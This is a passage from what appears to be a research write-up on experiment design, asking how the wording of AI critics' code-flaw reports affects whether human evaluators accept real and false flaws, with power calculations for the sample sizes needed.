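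| More | No change or fewer | The wording helps evaluators judge, which counts against it |

The mechanistic version could easily produce a different result from the other two because it states facts about the program. An evaluator who reads that the check omits the closing slash can find the slash in the code. If she accepts the false flaw anyway, she isn't checking, and better wording won't fix that.

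A small experiment could detect leniency but little else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted false flaws from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 judgements of false flaws for each version. Detecting a change of 0.2 in d' would take roughly 1,250 judgements of real flaws and as many of false ones for each version. Across the five versions, that is 12,500 judgements, which would take programmers about 2,080 hours at ten minutes each. These calculations assume that all judgements are independent, although judgements by the same person or about the same program tend to be alike.

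Using identical text for real and false flaws also removes any difference in how critics write about them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features of explanations people trusted differed from those that predicted whether the AI was correct. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a critic's own unedited reports to learn whether this holds for critiques.
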